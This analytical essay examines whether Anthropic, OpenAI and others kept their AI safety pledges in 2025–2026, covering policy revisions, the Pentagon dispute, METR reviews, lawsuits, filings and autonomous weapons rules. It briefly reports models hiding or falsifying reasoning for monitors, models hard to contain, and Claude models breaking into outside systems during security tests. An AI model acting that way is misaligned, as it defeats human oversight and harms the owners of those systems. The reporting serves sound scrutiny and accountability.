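Anthropic said it made the May change because the main danger was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but the timing suggests that the company may have been adjusting the standard to what it could meet by the launch.

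### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Contents |
|---|---|
| Removed | The commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did; the plan to set fixed lists of safeguards for future levels |
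| Kept | The existing ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promised to maintain or improve; an officer in charge of the policy; channels for staff to report violations |
| Moved into recommendations for the industry | Security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves; controls on insiders up to the chief executive; strong evidence that advanced models have no dangerous goals |
| Added | Risk reports every three to six months; a roadmap of safety goals; outside review of some risk reports; promises that depend on competitors |

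The additions are weaker than a list of them suggests. Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than "hard commitments", although it promises to grade its progress openly. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. But the additions are mostly promises to publish information, the kind of promise AI developers have kept best.

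Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced the new version. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and newer models were out before it finished. The second reason was that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The third was that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest of its five levels of security for model weights.

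In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The same argument could have been made in 2023. Anthropic says it recognised then that some later safeguards would probably be too hard to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. A sceptical reader in 2023 could have asked what the company would do without that help.

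Anthropic also says it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. If that was the realistic alternative, the open withdrawal was better for outsiders, who would have had trouble noticing a diluted standard.

### Broken, or revised before the test?

*Time* reported the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. The charge that Anthropic broke a commitment is understandable, because a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. The policy was also part of why some employees had joined the company and some outsiders had defended it.

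The reply is that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, since version 3.0 keeps the ASL-3 protections. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies could achieve much of their purpose without being "ironclad". He had hoped that governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. His argument is a reasonable defence of having had the policy, but it should have worried a forecaster who had treated the pause clause as ironclad.

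The policy contained many promises, and they don't all get the same code.

| Promise | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | One round finished three days late | Broken, narrowly |
| Define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped in March 2025, before the first ASL-3 model | Revised before the test |
| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when a model needs them | Applied in May 2025 | Kept, under a standard narrowed eight days earlier |
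| Pause if safeguards for higher levels aren't ready | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Revised before the test |

The last code relies on Anthropic's own account of its models. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It also said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required subjective judgements. Someone who thinks the model had crossed the threshold could argue that the test had already begun. But at that threshold the old policy specifically required a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and the company published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway. "Revised before the test" is therefore probably the right code for the pause clause.

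Anthropic revised its pause clause after 29 months. The revision is mainly a reason to doubt that the company's rules will last, whereas breaking the clause would have been a reason to doubt that Anthropic follows its rules while they are in force.

Suppose a promise has a 50% chance of still being in force when its condition arises. Suppose Anthropic keeps 90% of the promises still in force, and does the promised thing 30% of the time after withdrawing a promise. The chance that it does what it promised is then 45% plus 15%, or 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can almost always follow its current rules and still be only moderately likely to do what it once promised.

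### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The changes went in both directions.

In April Anthropic stated explicitly that it remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but raises the required capability, since a model must be able to replace scarce world-class experts.

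Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, requires the company to disclose when it has redacted parts of a risk report. But the company now has to share the unredacted report with only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. This leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, though it also reduces the risk of a leak.

The threshold for automating AI research changed most. In February, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company would "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research.

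Doubling here refers to the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July version also excludes the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. This made the threshold harder to cross, four months before Anthropic said it had done so.

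### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also tied their safeguards to what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would confirm beforehand that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

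Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards do little good unless every relevant developer has them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

Anthropic's current clauses work in the opposite direction, requiring the company to delay in two scenarios. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

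| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | One rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rivals don't adopt similar protections | No rival is close, or all of them have strong protections |
| What follows | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Google may not adopt some safeguards | Anthropic must delay if its own protections fall short |
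| Public notice | Promised | Not specified | A published analysis of competitors, if Anthropic relies on their risks to justify its own |

With clauses like these, predicting one company's safeguards requires predicting what its least careful rival will do. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have four relevant competitors, and each competitor has an 80% chance of keeping strong safeguards over the next year. If the chances are independent, all four will do so only 41% of the time. OpenAI would be free to loosen its requirements in the other 59% of cases. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals would apply in at most 41% of cases. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because the companies watch each other and one lapse could lead to others.

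The clauses don't show how likely a company is to use them. OpenAI's is the most useful to outsiders because it gives them a public acknowledgement to watch for. The United States abandoned its submarine rules in 1941, after other signatories had done so, even though no clause allowed it. Companies under the same pressure might also loosen their safeguards with or without a written exception, but a written one at least helps forecasters identify which rivals to study.

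### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, it refused to drop its ban on the US military using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Defense Department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was already running on classified networks.

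The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. If it refused, it could lose the contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise military systems. Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate.

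Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that neither limit had obstructed the military's work so far. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

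By both accounts, the department had no plans for the uses in question, and the argument was about who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic's limits still allowed foreign intelligence work and weapons with a human in control, and Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons once the technology was more reliable.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said the agreement protected much the same limits.

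Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's filing to sell shares that autumn listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors.

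The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic could lose, because other customers might leave to protect their own government business. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though he had a reason to stress the harm because the company was asking for an injunction. Anthropic could still afford its position. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion.

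The refusal may also have offset some of its cost by attracting recruits. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. But nobody could have counted on that in February, when a hostile government was threatening much of the company's business. The refusal is therefore a much better costly signal than anything in a safety framework.

The two limits should be coded "kept", at least through the confrontation. A reader of version 3.0 might have expected Anthropic to give way here too, but the limits differed from the pause clause in ways that probably mattered. They were specific and already in force, and keeping them cost revenue without letting a competitor build more advanced models first.

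### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a system card judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can be met if Anthropic expects the pace of progress to double, even if it hasn't doubled yet.

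Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. By 10 November it had removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the safety documents could have missed the news. Securities law lets investors sue over misleading filings, which probably led Anthropic to word this one more carefully than it would a blog post.

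The filing gave few details about which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Under the 2023 policy, a threshold like this was the kind of event that could have led to a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans at this point are to:

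- pursue ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central records of all important AI development work and use AI to search them for threats;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its public reward scheme;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

Some of this was already done. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. The central records and the next risk report are better tests. The last report came out in August and the longest permitted gap is six months, so the next is due by the end of February 2027. Outside review of that report may not be compulsory, because the rule requiring it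 applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its finding on models it doesn't have yet.

Anthropic was required to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all of them had the risks under control, and neither scenario clearly applied. After reading the first filing in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down on its own.

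On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation to slow AI development and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

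Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) described an experimental rule in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Under this rule, after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

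This is close to what the 2023 clause would have required, and it came nine months after Anthropic withdrew that clause. A forecaster who assumed the company would do only what its current text required would have been wrong. But the old clause would have given outsiders something to check, because it tied the pause to safeguards that Anthropic had to specify. In November 2026 Anthropic chose the standard itself, and it will also decide whether it has met that standard.

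It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up about half of it. But outsiders can't tell whether training would have begun in November, and the company benefits from better security anyway. Investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

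Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but he said Anthropic would extend its own delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be fairly good evidence that Anthropic is holding itself to a real standard, since each extra week gives competitors time to catch up. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will learn much less, because Anthropic could have met a demanding standard or settled for an easier one.

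## Court exhibits, outside evaluators and leaks as evidence on AI developers

Historians may never see the full archives of OpenAI or Anthropic, but in 2026 outsiders got some information from inside both companies. A lawsuit forced OpenAI and its founders to hand over emails and a private journal. Anthropic let an outside evaluator read internal data. Employees talked to reporters or resigned, and Anthropic had to describe its business to investors under securities law. Readers can use each of these sources as an early check on public statements, provided they know who picked the evidence.

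### Musk v. OpenAI

In December 2015 OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk co-founded it and gave it about $38 million. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the original non-profit kept 26% of it. Musk sued, accusing Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026.

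When OpenAI launched, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. Within a month, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. OpenAI had removed the open-source aim from its founding certificate by 2022, according to the account of the closing arguments in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Someone who relied on the certificate could have learned of the change about six years after the founders discussed it.

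In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to start a for-profit company and who would control it. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. But in his journal from around that time, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and called his public commitment to the non-profit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*.

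Brockman's full sentence about the lie was conditional. He wrote in November 2017 that if OpenAI became a benefit corporation three months later, a commitment to the non-profit would have been a lie. That reads more like worry about making a false promise than an admission of having made one. It is still good evidence that he thought OpenAI's structure might change soon.

Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). His testimony and his journal could both be accurate, because someone who expects to change an organization's structure has good reason not to promise to keep it. The journal casts doubt on the reassurance in Altman's email, at least as a description of what Brockman wanted. But as one founder's journal, it can't establish what Altman or Sutskever intended.

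Musk was also less committed to the nonprofit structure than he suggested in his lawsuit. Altman testified that Musk had wanted total control of any for-profit company, at least initially, and had suggested taking 90% of the equity. If that is right, by late 2017 neither side was strongly attached to the structure they had announced two years earlier. An outsider with all of these papers would probably have expected OpenAI to change its structure within a few years, which the 2015 announcement alone gave little reason to expect.

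Lawyers on each side chose which documents to put forward. Musk's lawyers looked for the most damaging lines in the journal, and OpenAI objected that they had cherry-picked them from hundreds of pages of reflective writing. OpenAI had published Sutskever's email about openness because it helped show that Musk had known and agreed. This is better than a company choosing alone, since each side has a reason to supply what the other left out, but neither side had much reason to produce documents that embarrassed both.

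On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were two to three years, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

That verdict doesn't settle what the founders intended, because a claim can fail because it was filed too late, whether or not anyone made or broke a promise. The judge's earlier ruling doesn't settle it either. In January she wrote that the journal entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", but she was deciding only whether the case should go to trial. At that stage a judge reads the evidence in the plaintiff's favour and asks whether a jury could reasonably side with the plaintiff.

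The trial added much less about OpenAI's present safety policies, since the dispute was about money and control. Jeremy Kolter, a board member and AI safety researcher, testified that about 200 people worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. The number is useful because he gave it under oath, but it covers several teams with different jobs, including one that investigates misuse. Musk's lawyer also asked Altman about former colleagues who had accused him of lying, including about safety processes. Altman disputed some of the descriptions and conceded a "breakdown of trust" with the old board. The judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts, and readers of live coverage can easily forget this.

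### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic let METR, an evaluation group, read much more recent material, a private version of its *Risk Report* (2026). The public version, released in August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated AI research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published two reviews of the private version and a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

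| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research assessment and review, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report only | The private report, extensive internal data, about fifteen staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redaction; it used neither | Redaction of non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low for the models of mid-July |
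| METR's main criticism | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment | The report understated how much research had accelerated |

In the October review, METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

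A forecast depends heavily on why METR agreed that the risk was low. Good safeguards might keep the risk low for the next model, but if the risk was low only because the models were limited, the conclusion could be out of date within months.

This was a fairly light check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but could not independently check its facts. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on their draft, none of which altered a conclusion.

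### One sentence in two versions

The November work allows an unusually direct comparison between a public statement and an internal one. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the internal version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

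The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. If the best estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but most readers of "not yet" would probably still have guessed a much smaller one. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

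The difference mattered because a doubling was also Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed that threshold by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not do the investigation, went further after reading the results and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted her on 9 November, the day before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

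METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and the dates when most employees could start using each model.

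Those dates and scores filled a gap in the public record. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise progress at the old pace. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Most of the METR team estimated about twice the earlier rate but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

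METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and its terms let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is better than an archive with undisclosed gaps, because readers at least know that evidence is missing.

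A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's agreement is some evidence for the conclusions, because the company was conceding a point it had played down in its own August report. But Anthropic and METR both used the same internal figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. METR also neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the tests itself.

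On 15 October, while METR was still working, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis. The November redactions suggest that, under such terms, a company can let an evaluator publish any conclusion and still keep most of the reasons for it secret.

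Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

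The point about access is hard to answer. But METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November, which an evaluator mainly trying to please its host would be unlikely to do. The ties may still influence which questions it asks or how hard it pushes for disclosure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a different problem, which is that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and the science of measuring loss of control is immature. Even an auditor with perfect access would have to rely on judgement, which outsiders could not assess without the underlying evidence.

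A developer can also find errors by accident while preparing for an evaluator. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. The first disclosure was wrong for about six weeks, and Anthropic might not have found the mistake without METR's visit.

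### Staff who talk and staff who leave

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

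An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that the strongest models were hard to control.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it is weak evidence of how common the view is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 3% held this view, a reporter would still have 300 possible sources, and worried people are more likely to talk than contented ones. Some of the sources may have worked elsewhere, since Mills describes them as familiar with the debates and does not always call them employees.

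The report gives better evidence of what happened than of how many people were worried. An evaluator with access could check whether a model escaped its controls in a test. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models soon afterwards, as Eadicicco reported, which fits what the sources had described. The claim that executives were out of touch with the risks is harder to assess. Altman and Amodei had both publicly supported limits on the pace of development, so the sources were mostly questioning whether they would act on what they said.

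The report doesn't contradict METR's view that the risk was low. METR was judging the models of mid-July and agreed largely because those models had limited capabilities, whereas Mills's sources were talking about stronger models four months later.

Two employees who resigned that autumn criticized their employers under their own names. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports,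 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Resigning usually means giving up a high salary and unvested shares, so it is good evidence that the person means what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because someone with the same information may have stayed. Robinson's departure probably deserves more weight than most, since Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and would have known how they compared with the company's internal work. But a complaint about a broken culture is too general for an outsider to know which statements in the reports to doubt.

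Kahn's sources on OpenAI's compute pledge were more useful in that respect because they agreed on one specific fact that bore directly on the pledge.

### What a company tells investors

Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed an S-1 by late October. A company files this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Under American law, investors in the offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in the S-1 even if the mistake was honest. If the false statement is in a blog post, they generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

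Anthropic's statements on the speed of its research vary with these rules. In August it published the sentence saying it had not yet reached a factor of two. In early November its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic gave a definite answer on the threshold only in the amended filing a few days later. Intervening events and METR's assessment may explain some of the difference.

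Filings contain long lists of possible disasters because a company may be sued for leaving out a serious risk but usually pays nothing for listing one that never happens. The mention of human extinction in Anthropic's filings is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Blog posts tend to understate risks, since companies use them to attract customers and staff.

The informative part of a filing is usually a change from "could happen" to "has happened". Courts have allowed investors to sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so lawyers have a strong reason to update the wording. Anthropic made such a change on 2 November, when it added that it had already noticed a large acceleration only afterwards. An analyst comparing drafts, as the wartime analysts compared broadcasts, should look for these changes first.

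Filings are a poor guide to voluntary restraint, because companies face little legal risk if they leave out their plans to be careful. Mowshowitz expected no voluntary slowdown based on Anthropic's October filing, but Amodei announced the training delay a month later.

### How far each source can correct a policy

The following order is for someone who wants to know whether a published safety policy describes what a developer actually does.

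1. Evaluators with access to internal records. METR could set a published sentence beside its private version less than three months after publication. Nobody else outside Anthropic could have done that.
2. Court exhibits. People write journals and emails without expecting strangers to read them, and a company can't withhold them just because they are embarrassing. But a court only compels papers relevant to the lawsuit, and no case has yet turned on whether a developer followed its safety framework.
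3. Securities filings. The company writes them itself, so they can correct a policy only on points where its lawyers see a danger in staying quiet.
4. Specific claims from staff. These can expose a broken promise that no document reveals, as with the compute pledge, but an outsider needs several sources or some later confirmation.
5. General warnings from staff. They are a reason to look harder at a policy and to widen the range of a forecast, without showing which part of the policy is wrong.

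Court exhibits and METR's reviews are nearly equal in strength as evidence, and which is better depends on the question. METR's reviews are better for learning how a company measures risk, and court exhibits for learning what its leaders wanted. A subpoena could combine the advantages of both, and Mowshowitz has urged Congress to use one to obtain METR's full report.

For a forecast due within a year, securities filings should probably rank above court exhibits because they are more current. Anthropic amended its filing twice in about two weeks, whereas what Brockman wrote in 2017 did not become public until 2026.

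## Governments' declared AI policies against their conduct

Outsiders have seen some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's files through Musk's lawsuit and METR's reviews, but no government has opened its AI files in a similar way. The United States can keep most secret papers closed for 25 years, Britain opens most of its records after 20, and China has no schedule that historians can rely on. U.S. papers on the 2025 chip decisions may therefore stay closed until about 2050. For now, outsiders can check a government's statements only against its public conduct, such as the rules it issues and the laws it passes, and the occasional leaked memo.

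A government's public conduct usually shows whether it followed its announced AI policy, but not the reason if it didn't. Its leaders may have changed their minds or never meant to follow it. Its agencies may have lacked the staff, money or technical standards to carry it out. Or a new government may have dropped its predecessor's policy.

### Autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons allows more than many people think. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

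According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the American rule requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon may then operate without a person approving each strike. A commander could study an area, conclude that only enemy vehicles were there, and launch a drone that finds and destroys them without further approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons. Part of the apparent gap here, as with nuclear targeting in 1973, comes from people misunderstanding the declared policy.

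The directive's firmer requirements are procedural. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version. The think tank CNAS (2023) thought changing that wording would have been very significant, because American diplomats had relied on it in United Nations talks.

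In 2025 and 2026 the pressure to field autonomous weapons grew much faster than the rules changed:

- In January 2026 the department decided to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, which led to its dispute with Anthropic.
- In June President Trump told the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported.
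- By early July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*.
- On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, as described by Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

Two months after that speech, officials issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines for setting up the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026). The memo is a rare glimpse of an operational plan and suggests that the announcement was serious, although officials could still miss the deadlines.

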